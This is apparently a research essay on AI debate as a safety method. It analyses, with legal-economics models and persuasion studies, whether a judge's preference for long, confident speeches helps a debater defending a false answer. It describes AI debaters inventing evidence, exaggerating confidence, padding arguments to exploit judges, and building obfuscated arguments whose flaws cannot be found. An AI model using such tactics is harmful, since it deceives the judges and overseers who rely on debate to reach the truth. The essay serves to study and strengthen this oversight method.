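This resembles best-of-N selection, with each party choosing its own N as it goes. Suppose the true harm is $100,000 and experts' estimates are spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000. An estimate costs the plaintiff $4,000 and the defendant $1,000. On average, the plaintiff stops after two and a half estimates and the defendant after five, and the expected award is $95,000. If both paid the same fee, the expected award would equal the true harm. The party with cheaper access to experts gains even though no expert lies and the court favors neither side.

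Daughety and Reinganum also show that the award can be biased even when fees are equal. They consider a pool in which most estimates are low and a few are extremely high, with an average equal to the true harm. If estimates are expensive, the plaintiff buys few and probably misses the high ones, so the award tends to be too low. If they are cheap, the plaintiff keeps buying until it finds a high one, and the award tends to be too high. The unbiased result with equal fees therefore also depends on a balanced pool of evidence.

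Unequal stakes can have the same effect as making persuasion harder for one side. In antitrust suits brought by a small firm against a dominant one, Hovenkamp and Salop find that the dominant firm invests more because it has more to lose, and the smaller firm wins less often than it should. Debate avoids this problem if the designers reward the two sides symmetrically, because one side's gain then equals the other's loss. But symmetric rewards do not make persuasion equally hard for both sides.

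### When competition corrects a biased jury

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) presents the most hopeful of the legal models. Its jurors favor one party before the trial and do not realize that the parties select their evidence. They still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) explains the model with a coin whose probability of heads, p, represents the defendant's true liability. Each party flips the coin as often as it likes and pays for each flip. The plaintiff reports only heads, and the defendant reports only tails. The jury treats the reports as a random sample and combines them with its prior belief, which acts like heads and tails it had already seen.

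Suppose p = 0.7 and a flip costs both parties the same. The plaintiff needs about 1.4 flips on average to get a head, and the defendant needs about 3.3 to get a tail. If the stakes leave the jury with 40 items in mind, including its prior belief, the parties stop when 28 of them are heads, and the jury's estimate is 70%.

A jury with a neutral prior might start with the equivalent of six heads and six tails. The plaintiff then reports 22 heads and the defendant six tails, for a total of 28 heads and 12 tails. A jury biased toward the defendant might start with two heads and ten tails. The plaintiff then reports 26 heads and the defendant only two tails, so the total is the same. The defendant spends less because the jury's prior already includes most of the tails it would have paid for.

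This works because favorable evidence is cheaper for the party the truth favors, in exactly the right proportion. It also requires that flips cost both parties the same and that neither party can fake one. If a flip cost the plaintiff four times as much, the jury's estimate would be 37% instead of 70%. The model therefore rules out by assumption the inequality that causes the harm in the debate model.

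Competition also doesn't always remove the bias completely. Suppose the jury starts with the equivalent of two heads and 20 tails. The defendant would like fewer tails but cannot take any away, so it reports nothing. The plaintiff has to work against the bias alone, and the estimate comes out at about 61%. In *Does jury bias matter?* (2000), Farmer and Pecorino make the general point that the bias disappears completely only when both parties choose some evidence. They add that a strong prior also worsens the quality of the cases that plaintiffs bring and defendants contest.

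Farmer and Pecorino also try a different form of bias and find that it generally does affect the result. Botelho describes it as a bias that multiplies evidence instead of adding to it. In the coin model, a jury that counted every head twice would estimate a true liability of 70% as 82%. The defendant cannot cancel this by flipping more, because the jury also double-counts each new head the plaintiff reports.

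The bakery owner gives the same credit to anyone who writes at length, so her bias neither gives one side a head start nor adds weight to one side's evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi's result therefore doesn't directly apply to her, although it does show that competition can work even when the judge is biased and unaware of the debaters' tactics.

### What has to hold in an AI debate

Kovařík and Carey ask when the best strategy in an AI debate leads to the true answer. In the model they analyze most closely, a question depends on separate features, and a debater reveals the value of one feature each turn. If each debater has at least as many turns as the question has relevant features, the best play leads to the truth, because either debater could reveal all of them on its own and its opponent could not keep the judge from the right answer. If the question has even one more relevant feature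 than each debater has turns, the error in the worst case is as large as possible.

In their model, one side can face a harder task even when the judge has no preference for style. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, and they do. The true side must reveal ten features to prove it, while the false side only needs to talk about something else. If the true side has five turns and the judge thinks each part is as likely to be broken as not, she ends the debate giving the true answer a 1 in 32 chance. A debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that its opponent needs several turns to explain away. In both cases the true side needs more turns to make the same progress, which is another form of unequal access.

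The favorable result assumes that the debaters have enough turns and never lie about a feature. It also assumes that the judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each feature is and updates them correctly on each feature she sees, although she ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work and suggest modeling them with inaccurate starting beliefs, which would not capture a preference for long or confident speeches. They expect that the failures they found in the worst cases might become normal with a biased judge.

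They leave out lying because it is a bad move when the opponent can point out a false claim and the judge can then test it and punish the liar. The bakery owner has not read the log, so she could punish the false side for its invented thermostat reading only if she opened the log at the right page.

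## Whether freedom to say false things is an advantage

A judge's neutral bias can turn against the truth if style comes more cheaply to the false side. The bakery debate suggests one reason why it might, since only the false side was free to invent a thermostat reading. The general argument has four steps:

1. A truth-bound debater, which says only what it believes and with the confidence it has, chooses from fewer speeches than a debater that may say anything.
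2. Having more speeches to choose from never makes a debater worse off.
3. Some of the extra speeches score higher on style than any honest one.
4. The false side has these extra speeches and the true side does not, so the false side gains more from the judge's bias.

The claim about fewer speeches is true by definition. The other three depend on facts about the judge and the debaters.

### When more choice cannot hurt

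Let H be the set of honest speeches and S the set of all speeches. Let w(s, r) be a debater's chance of winning with speech s when its opponent replies with r. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the best chance the debater can guarantee itself is

max over s in S of min over r of w(s, r).

Every honest speech is also in S, so this maximum is at least as high as the one over H. If the opponent can refute every lie, the debater can still give its best honest speech and do no worse than if it were limited to H.

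This reasoning assumes that the debater picks its best option. A half-trained debater may instead tell a lie that loses a debate the truth would have won, so having more options can also hurt it. The reasoning also assumes that w stays the same, which requires the judge to react to a given speech the same way whether or not the speaker was free to lie.

An experienced judge might not be fooled by exaggeration. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a speaker who knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a product, and wants the listener to think it is higher than it is. The speaker bears a penalty for exaggerating, and each further bit of exaggeration adds more to the penalty than the last. In the equilibria Kartik concentrates on, almost every speaker exaggerates anyway. The listener expects this and discounts what she hears, so on average she isn't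 deceived.

Suppose debaters habitually add 15 percentage points to their confidence and the bakery owner has learned to subtract 15. A debater that is 65% sure claims 80%, and the owner correctly concludes 65%. A truth-bound debater that is 80% sure also claims 80%, and the owner again concludes 65%, which is too low. The exaggerator gains nothing by exaggerating and still suffers the drawbacks of lying. If all speakers could bind themselves to the truth and the owner knew it, she would reach the same conclusions and nobody would suffer those drawbacks. The freedom to lie is therefore a burden here, although a speaker that gave it up alone would be at a disadvantage.

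Discounting works less well near the top of the scale, because nobody can claim to be more than certain. In Kartik's model, the speakers with the highest values all make the highest possible claim, so the listener cannot fully tell them apart. Almost all speakers make that claim when the penalty for lying is very small, but almost all stay close to the truth when it is very large.

A frozen judge cannot learn to discount claims more heavily as the debaters learn to exaggerate. Because w stays fixed, whatever discount she starts with, having more choice in what to say cannot hurt a debater that chooses well. This step of the argument therefore holds for a frozen judge, the setting where judge hacking is most dangerous, but is doubtful when the judge keeps learning.

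The extra speeches open to a liar have more of some stylistic features but not others. If the owner stops being impressed after 500 words, and a truth-bound debater has 500 words of true things to say about yeast, the freedom to invent more adds nothing. A truth-bound debater can also be as fluent as a liar. But if it is 80% confident in its answer, it cannot claim to be certain, so a judge who rewards certainty gives the liar an advantage that no honest speech can match.

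### Arguing for the truth and telling the truth

The last step of the argument assumes that the debater on the true side can say only true things. In most debate experiments that debater can also say false things, because the experimenters prompt, select or train both sides to win. It could, for example, invent a laboratory test that found the yeast dead.

Suppose exaggeration adds 1 to the margin of whichever side uses it, and the true side's substance margin is 0.8. If neither side exaggerates, or both do, the true side wins 69% of the time. If only the false side exaggerates, the true side wins 45% of the time. If only the true side does, it wins 86% of the time. The reversal in the bakery debate therefore happens only when the false side exaggerates and the true side doesn't.

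If both debaters are equally free to lie, any advantage one has over the other must come from the material its answer offers. The debater defending the true answer can quote real log entries, so it needs to invent less. The debater defending the false answer can tailor its evidence to the judge's preferences, but must keep it consistent with anything the opponent might quote. Logic alone doesn't show which advantage is greater.

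Economic models also predict that the side that is right sometimes exaggerates. In Vaccari (2021), *Competition in Signaling*, two speakers know the same fact and want opposite decisions, and each incurs a larger penalty for a bigger misstatement. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, both speakers tell the truth when the facts are extreme enough. In less clear cases, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, including the speaker whose preferred decision is correct.

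A deterrent that grows with the size of the lie still favors the truth. Suppose the decision maker should say yes whenever a score is above zero, and the true score is 2. The speaker who wants a yes can report 6 by exaggerating the score by 4, but the speaker who wants a no must misstate it by 8 to report −6. When the two speakers have similar stakes and face similar deterrents, and neither has a head start, the decision maker in Vaccari's model follows the more extreme report. This gives her some protection because the side that is right can make an extreme claim with a smaller lie. AI debaters would face a similar deterrent only if larger lies were easier to catch or drew heavier penalties.

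A debater can also argue for a false answer using only true statements. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. Deception does not require lying. In the bakery case, a debater could truthfully point out that thermostats drift with age and that heat drives the last expansion of a loaf, and leave the owner to draw the wrong conclusion. A rule against false statements would exclude the invented reading but still allow these facts.

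### What exposure costs a liar

The main counterweight to the larger-choice argument is that an opponent can expose a lie. Let b be what the lie adds to the liar's margin through style, p the probability of exposure, and L the amount the margin loses if exposure happens. The expected gain is

b − pL.

Kartik mentions a cost of the same form, a fixed chance of detection combined with a penalty that grows with the lie.

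Suppose that the invented thermostat reading gives the false side another 100 words, which are worth 0.5 to the owner, and that she takes off 2 if she learns of the invention. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected gain from lying is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With a 40% chance, it is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The lie breaks even when the chance of exposure is b/L = 0.5/2 = 25%.

Debaters want to win, however, and an extra point of margin doesn't always raise the chance of winning by the same amount. Take d = 0.8 again, so that the false side wins 31% of honest debates. An undetected lie raises this to 43%, and an exposed one lowers it to 9%. Lying therefore improves the false side's overall chance as long as the chance of exposure is below about 35%. The true side starts at 69%, and the same lie would raise its chance to 79% if undetected and lower it to 33% if exposed. Because the true side is ahead,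 it has more to lose from exposure, and lying helps it only when exposure is less likely than about 21%.

The table follows from these numbers, with each side able to tell one such lie and choosing whatever gives it the better chance.

| Chance of exposure | True side wins if it may lie too | True side wins if it is truth-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% (both lie) | 57% |
| 10% | 67% (both lie) | 61% |
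| 30% | 67% (only the false side lies) | 67% |
| 40% | 69% (nobody lies) | 69% |

At a 30% chance of exposure, both sides are free to lie, but only the false side does. The true side stays honest because lying would not help it. So one side can lie more than the other even when both are equally scrupulous, although in this example the true side loses only two percentage points as a result. The serious damage occurs when exposure is rare and only the true side is bound to tell the truth. The values of b and L are illustrative, and a larger style benefit or a milder penalty would make lying advantageous more often.

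The probability p is the chance that the opponent notices the lie and spends words on it, and that the judge recognizes that the accusation is correct. If the opponent challenges nine lies in ten but the judge accepts only half of those challenges, p is 45%.

A debater that is free to lie can also accuse an honest opponent of lying. If the judge accepts a fraction f of such accusations, honest statements are risky too, and the advantage of a lie over an honest statement becomes b − (p − f)L. With p = 40% and f = 25%, the thermostat lie gains 0.2 instead of losing 0.3. To deter lies, the judge has to punish them noticeably more often than she punishes honest statements.

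An opponent therefore adds its own distortions but can also expose the other side's. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, compare one biased speaker with two speakers of opposite biases. Both situations have many possible equilibria, and the result could depend on which ones they compare, so they select one in each by applying the same restriction to the listener's beliefs.

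Under that restriction, adding an opponent leads to better decisions if the opponent loses enough by lying. As this loss grows, the opponent stops causing mistakes but still restrains the first speaker. An opponent also helps when the two speakers are mirror images. But a sufficiently skeptical listener can learn almost everything from a single biased speaker and may do better than with two. Vaccari similarly found in an earlier paper that when claims are hard to verify, a court can learn less from an adversarial procedure than from an inquisitorial one, in which the court leads the inquiry.

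### How a few fact-checks can help the false side

In a small experiment posted online in 2026, giving the judge a way to check claims made the verdicts worse, even though checking should raise the chance that false claims are exposed. An AI model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B then debated each question three times, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge could not.

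The judge could instead ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a claim. This checker was supposed to answer yes, no or "not addressed". The judge was either the 70-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter one. Each figure below is based on 318 verdicts.

| Checks allowed | False side wins, larger judge | False side wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
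| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these went wrong because the checker rejected a true or nearly true statement from the true side. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the checker answered no. The checks had thus raised f, the rate at which the judge punishes honest statements.

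With the smaller judge, about 80% of the new errors had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the false side to check, the checker confirmed it, and the judge gave the false side credit for being right.

The first of these problems comes partly from this checker, and a better checker might remove it. The smaller judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could also easily be chance, although the larger judge's jump from 1.9% to 8.8% is hard to explain that way. The larger judge made no errors when allowed 20 checks, but that was in only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors in that many about one time in seven.

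The first row of the table favors debate. Without access to the facts, the larger judge chose the wrong answer in fewer than 2% of debates. But nobody had trained the false side or selected its speeches to exploit the judge, so its lies may have been much less effective than optimized ones.

### Lying when nobody answers back

Three persuasion studies are relevant to b, the benefit of lying when there is no opponent to expose it. In each study, a single AI tried to change people's minds.

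In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study with 3,832 participants. It covered 28 policy topics on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. The AI models wrote arguments under four prompts. One called for a compelling case, one for expert rhetoric and one for logical reasoning, while the last allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. This last prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

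This result fits the larger-choice argument, but the study used early models and its prompts differed in more than honesty. Telling a model to invent evidence may also have led it to cite more evidence, and arguments built on evidence and logic worked better in this study than emotional ones.

A much larger experiment separates these explanations better. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims using AI, which they validated against professional fact-checkers. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

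Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. With openly available models, they also generated at least twelve drafts of each reply and chose the one scored highest by a model trained to predict persuasion. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although they did not select for false claims.

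To find out whether the falsehoods caused the persuasion, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points, so any benefit was probably small. But because inaccuracy rose so little, this was a mild test of lying. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

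This evidence suggests that a lie persuades mostly because it adds another claim, and that another true claim would have worked about as well. If so, the freedom to lie matters most to a debater that has run out of true things to say. The experiment can't show whether debaters defending a false answer run out more often, because the issues were political opinions without a correct answer.

### Which answer gains from the freedom

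*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a true side with a false one. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false and 2% as true, so the side arguing against a theory was nearly always right.

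In two of these experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence, whichever side it was on. In the third, the prompt required accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far beliefs moved toward the AI's side on average, and the share of the AI's supporting claims that a fact-checking model rated false.

| Model and instruction | Shift, arguing for the theory | Shift, arguing against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
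|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, may invent | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, must be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The AI had the same permission to lie on both sides, but it lied far more when arguing for the conspiracy theory. One would expect this if the true side has better material and less need to invent.

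Comparing the last two rows gives a rough measure of how much the freedom to lie helped each side. Under the truth instruction, the false side lost about 7 points and the true side about 2, though the smaller loss could be chance. The freedom therefore helped the false side more, as the larger-choice argument predicts, but when both sides could lie, neither had a clear advantage on average. When both were instructed to tell the truth, the true side was more than twice as persuasive as the false side.

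The nearest comparison to the bakery debate is between the truthful case against a theory (11.0 points) and the unrestrained case for one (11.9 or 13.6 points), and it is close to a tie. The figures come from separate groups of people, and those in the truthful condition were about eleven years younger on average. Costello and colleagues also did not preregister the experiment and describe its results as exploratory. The safest reading is that freedom to lie gave the false side little advantage over a true side that refused to lie.

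The instruction to be truthful worked partly by stopping the AI from playing its role. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory by laying out the facts. In these conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. Even when the AI did argue truthfully for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had when it was free to make things up. In a debate with assigned sides, some of the benefit of a truth rule might therefore come from debaters conceding when they are assigned the false side.

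The AI could still persuade people by telling the truth selectively. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment with the most accurate claims. When the AI promoted a theory in these conversations, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments where it was free to invent claims, and by 5.1 points where it had to be truthful. The AI could stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless.

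A fourth experiment used four leading models of the time and again permitted invention. Three of them moved belief strongly in both directions:

| Model | Shift, arguing for the theory | Shift, arguing against it | False claims, for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Gemini made the largest share of false claims and was the least persuasive of the three models when promoting conspiracy theories. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but their ranking doesn't support the idea that lying more makes a model more persuasive. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote and lowered belief in them by 14 points.

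### What an opponent might change

None of the three studies had an opponent in the conversation, so they measure how well lying works when there is no chance of exposure. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues did add something similar to exposure afterward, by having everyone who had heard an argument for a conspiracy theory talk with a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth, people who had heard an argument against a theory also went through a correction, which left the effect of that argument in place. If a debate opponent could do the same, lying would be a poor strategy for the false side.

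A debate opponent would have a harder job than the correcting AI, though. Before the correction began, participants read a notice that the first AI might have used false information, and they confirmed that they understood. The correcting AI could also see the whole conversation, including the first AI's instructions to mislead. The first AI could not reply, and participants had no reason to think that the correcting AI was trying to win. A debate judge hears the accusation from a debater that gains if she believes it, and then hears the accused debater deny it.

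The studies also do not show how an AI judge would react. When Anthropic had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments, their ratings did not match people's well. The benefit of a lie, the chance of exposure and the penalty for being caught could all differ when the judge is a language model.

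## Length: whether a false case can fill more space than a true one

Whether the bakery owner's preference for long speeches favors the false side depends on which side runs out of things to say first and how many words the opponent needs to answer each extra claim.

The false side seems to have the easier job. The log holds only a few entries about the yeast, but nothing limits the number of faults a debater can invent for an oven. A false claim is also quicker to make than to refute. "The six o'clock reading was thirty degrees low" takes eight words. The true side then has to explain that the log contains no such reading, describe what the log shows, and give the owner a reason to believe this account instead.

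### Ten assertions and five rebuttals

Suppose each side has 300 words, and rebutting an assertion takes 60. The false side can make ten assertions of 15 words each and still have 150 words for its main story. The true side can rebut only five of the ten, even if it spends no words on its own case.

Raising the word limit for both sides doesn't help. A rebuttal is four times as long as an assertion, so if the false side spends all its words on assertions, the true side can answer only a quarter of them at any limit. With 300 words each, the false side could make 20 assertions and the true side could answer five, leaving 15 unanswered. With 600 words each, the false side could make 40 and the true side could answer ten, leaving 30 unanswered.

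The effect of this depends on how much an unanswered assertion helps the side that made it. Suppose each one adds 0.2 to that side's margin, and the true side would otherwise lead by 0.8. Five unanswered assertions from the false side add 1.0 to its margin, which lowers the true side's chance of winning from 69% to 45%.

But the true side doesn't have to rebut anything. If it has ten short true points, it can make them in 150 words and cancel all ten false ones. It could make four new points in the 60 words that one rebuttal takes, so a debater with plenty of true material should often ignore the invented points. The false side gains from volume only when the true side runs short of material, as it did in the bakery, where the log contained just two good facts about the yeast.

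The owner's reaction to a proven lie also matters. If she subtracts 2 from the false side's margin when she learns that one assertion was invented, a single 60-word rebuttal cancels the gain from all ten. Refuting the false case takes many words only if the judge treats each assertion separately.

The structure of the false case also matters. If the argument about the oven needs all ten assertions, refuting one defeats it, but if each assertion is a separate reason to blame the oven, refuting five still leaves the other five to answer. A debater trying to exhaust its opponent therefore does better to offer many independent reasons.

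An analysis of real debates suggests that unanswered points are a problem for the true side, but not its biggest one. Khan and colleagues read the debates in which human judges had picked the wrong answer. In 26% of them, the true side had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. In 67%, it had chosen poor quotations from the story under discussion, often missing one that would have settled the matter. (One debate could have both faults.)

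### What limits invention

True detail can also be plentiful. The stories in that experiment were about 7,000 tokens long, and each debater had at most 450 words over three rounds. Neither side could run out of material, so being able to invent more could not make a speech longer.

Invented details also have to fit together. Ten inventions form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 36% with ten inventions and 85% with twenty. The true side avoids this risk because true statements about the same morning cannot contradict each other. The false side can reduce the risk by choosing unrelated inventions or by checking its speech before giving it. A contradiction hurts the false side only if the opponent or the judge notices it.

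Long speeches may backfire if the judge recognizes padding. How often this happens has changed as AI judges have improved.

### How much AI judges like length

In late 2023 and early 2024, AI judges favored longer arguments. Khan and colleagues had noticed that arguments revised after criticism won more often, but the revisions had also made them longer. To test the effect of length alone, they told debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Six such debaters competed in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Higher word targets produced higher ratings, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred long arguments even when they were weaker.

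A longer argument can also hold more evidence, so part of the gain from length may belong in the substance margin. Because every debater argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer, the tournament shows how much length helped a debater, but not which side could more easily argue at length.

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. If too few drafts passed, they shortened the overlong ones. These limits reduced the difference in length but didn't remove it. Over three rounds, a debater that wrote 150 words each time could still write 240 more words than one that wrote 70, which would be worth 1.2 to the bakery owner.

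Human judges were still accurate when both sides used long arguments. One preliminary experiment compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Human accuracy in debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% across the preliminary experiments, although each experiment used different questions.

Two studies from 2026 measured the preference for longer answers in newer AI judges and reached very different results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a standard set of paired chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model, which is practically zero.

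Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Five models appear in both studies:

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) |
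|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The correlations don't predict which models prefer padded answers. One likely reason is that ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge's preference for length can be hard to detect among its other reasons. Norman and colleagues also caution that their result rests on a single set of judging instructions. Soumik's test is closer to what a padding debater would do, but it used only 50 pairs, so the two negative scores could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five models preferred the longer answer in at least 88% of cases, so the models that resisted padding don't simply prefer shorter answers.

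*AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that judge spoken answers. When people rated two answers as equal, every model tested tended to prefer the longer one. The best model's ranking of the systems being compared still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, partly because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties and no system benefited from the bias more than the others. Debaters trained to win would have a reason to seek more benefit from the bias than their opponents get.

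A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers is therefore weak protection. Kenton and colleagues used a small 2025 Gemini model as their judge. Critics with no word limit learned to write much longer critiques and won almost every debate.

Length can also reduce the substance margin by making arguments harder to follow. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared language models' rankings of arguments in online debates with rankings calculated from which arguments supported or attacked others. With plain instructions, the models did best on the shortest quarter of arguments and worse on longer ones. Asking them to reason step by step made their performance more even across lengths.

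People may react differently again, because they can skim. Liu and colleagues made participants spend a minimum time on each speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Their uncertain estimate that a longer speech gained 11 points therefore applies to readers who had little chance to skip padding.

### Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A long false argument can win even if the judge does not prefer longer arguments. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics questions in which people acted as debaters and judge. Barnes and Christiano found rules that countered several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they had no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments.

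In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The argument has too many steps to check, and only a few are flawed. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no such factors can pick some number X and argue in two steps:

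1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one step must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false step would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is exceptionally hard, so failing to find the error proves little. In their physics debates, the honest debater had no such explanation.

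They also give a general recipe for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports its answer, then repeats the process to defend the claim itself. Before long it has either reached something true that it can defend or collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

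Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the error 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, every step she checks is correct, just as it would be in a sound argument. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, 20 successful checks raise her confidence that it is sound only to 50.5%.

Length can help the dishonest debater even when the judge's bias β is zero, because it lowers the chance of exposure when the honest debater has no specific lie to point to. An equally long reply doesn't restore the balance, though it would with a judge who merely likes length. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help either, because it can truthfully answer that it doesn't know which step is wrong.

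The same tactic works against true arguments. If the honest case is long, the dishonest debater can say that it must contain an error somewhere. In one of the physics debates, the honest argument already had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. The two sides' biggest disagreement on any of the most detailed claims was whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. If 60 independent steps were each 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 9%. To accept the true answer, the judge would have to repeatedly tell near-certainty from 96%, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

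True answers may need long arguments because experts rely on concepts and experience that a layperson doesn't share. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI. A model's own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out. The debater defending the true answer then can't fit the full argument in the space allowed, while a debater defending a false answer only has to write something that looks like such an argument.

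### Which tasks favor the longer false case

An opponent that can redo the whole argument can find the flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that under this kind of condition an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a small, fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. The result holds only if the debaters can write out reasoning that careful people could have checked in full, so it doesn't cover expert intuition that is hard to put into words.

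When the opponent cannot check everything, a long argument is safer if it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. An opponent that checks ten of the 66 at random will find a misreported one about 96% of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to overturn it, and ten random checks will find that paper only 20% of the time.

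Li, Xun and colleagues would let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Under this rule, a debater cannot defend a true answer if every argument for it is fragile. The researchers also prove that no debate format can do much better on these problems unless it uses some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

Even on the same task, the rules about what material debaters can use may decide which side benefits from more space. Khan and colleagues tested three such rules in debates about the same kind of stories. Judges were much more accurate when debaters could use only quotations, which a program compared with the text, than when debaters could add their own arguments. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could use only their own arguments because, according to Khan and colleagues, the false side could lie more easily. The false side cannot produce more quotations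 at will, since each one must already exist in the text.

| Task | Does length come cheaper to the false side? |
|---|---|
| A calculation that the opponent can redo | No. One short correction exposes the error. |
| A story, with quotations checked against the text | No. The false side cannot invent quotations that pass. |
| A private log that the judge cannot consult | Yes, if the true side has few facts and inventions go unpunished. |
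| Many separate sources, most of which must agree | No, if the claimed majority is large. Yes, if it is narrow. |
| A long chain in which every step must hold | Yes, if the opponent cannot work through the chain itself. |

The evidence for the table is uneven. An experiment measured the effect of checked quotations, the results on calculations and fragile arguments are theorems, and the private-log case rests on the word counts above. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same word targets, and the 2026 tests of judges involved no debaters, so neither measured how much longer the false side's speeches would become if both sides chose their own length.

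## Confidence and fluency: what calibration costs an honest speaker

An honest debater arguing for the truth can match an opponent's long speech if they have enough facts, but they can match an opponent's claim of certainty only if they are certain themselves.

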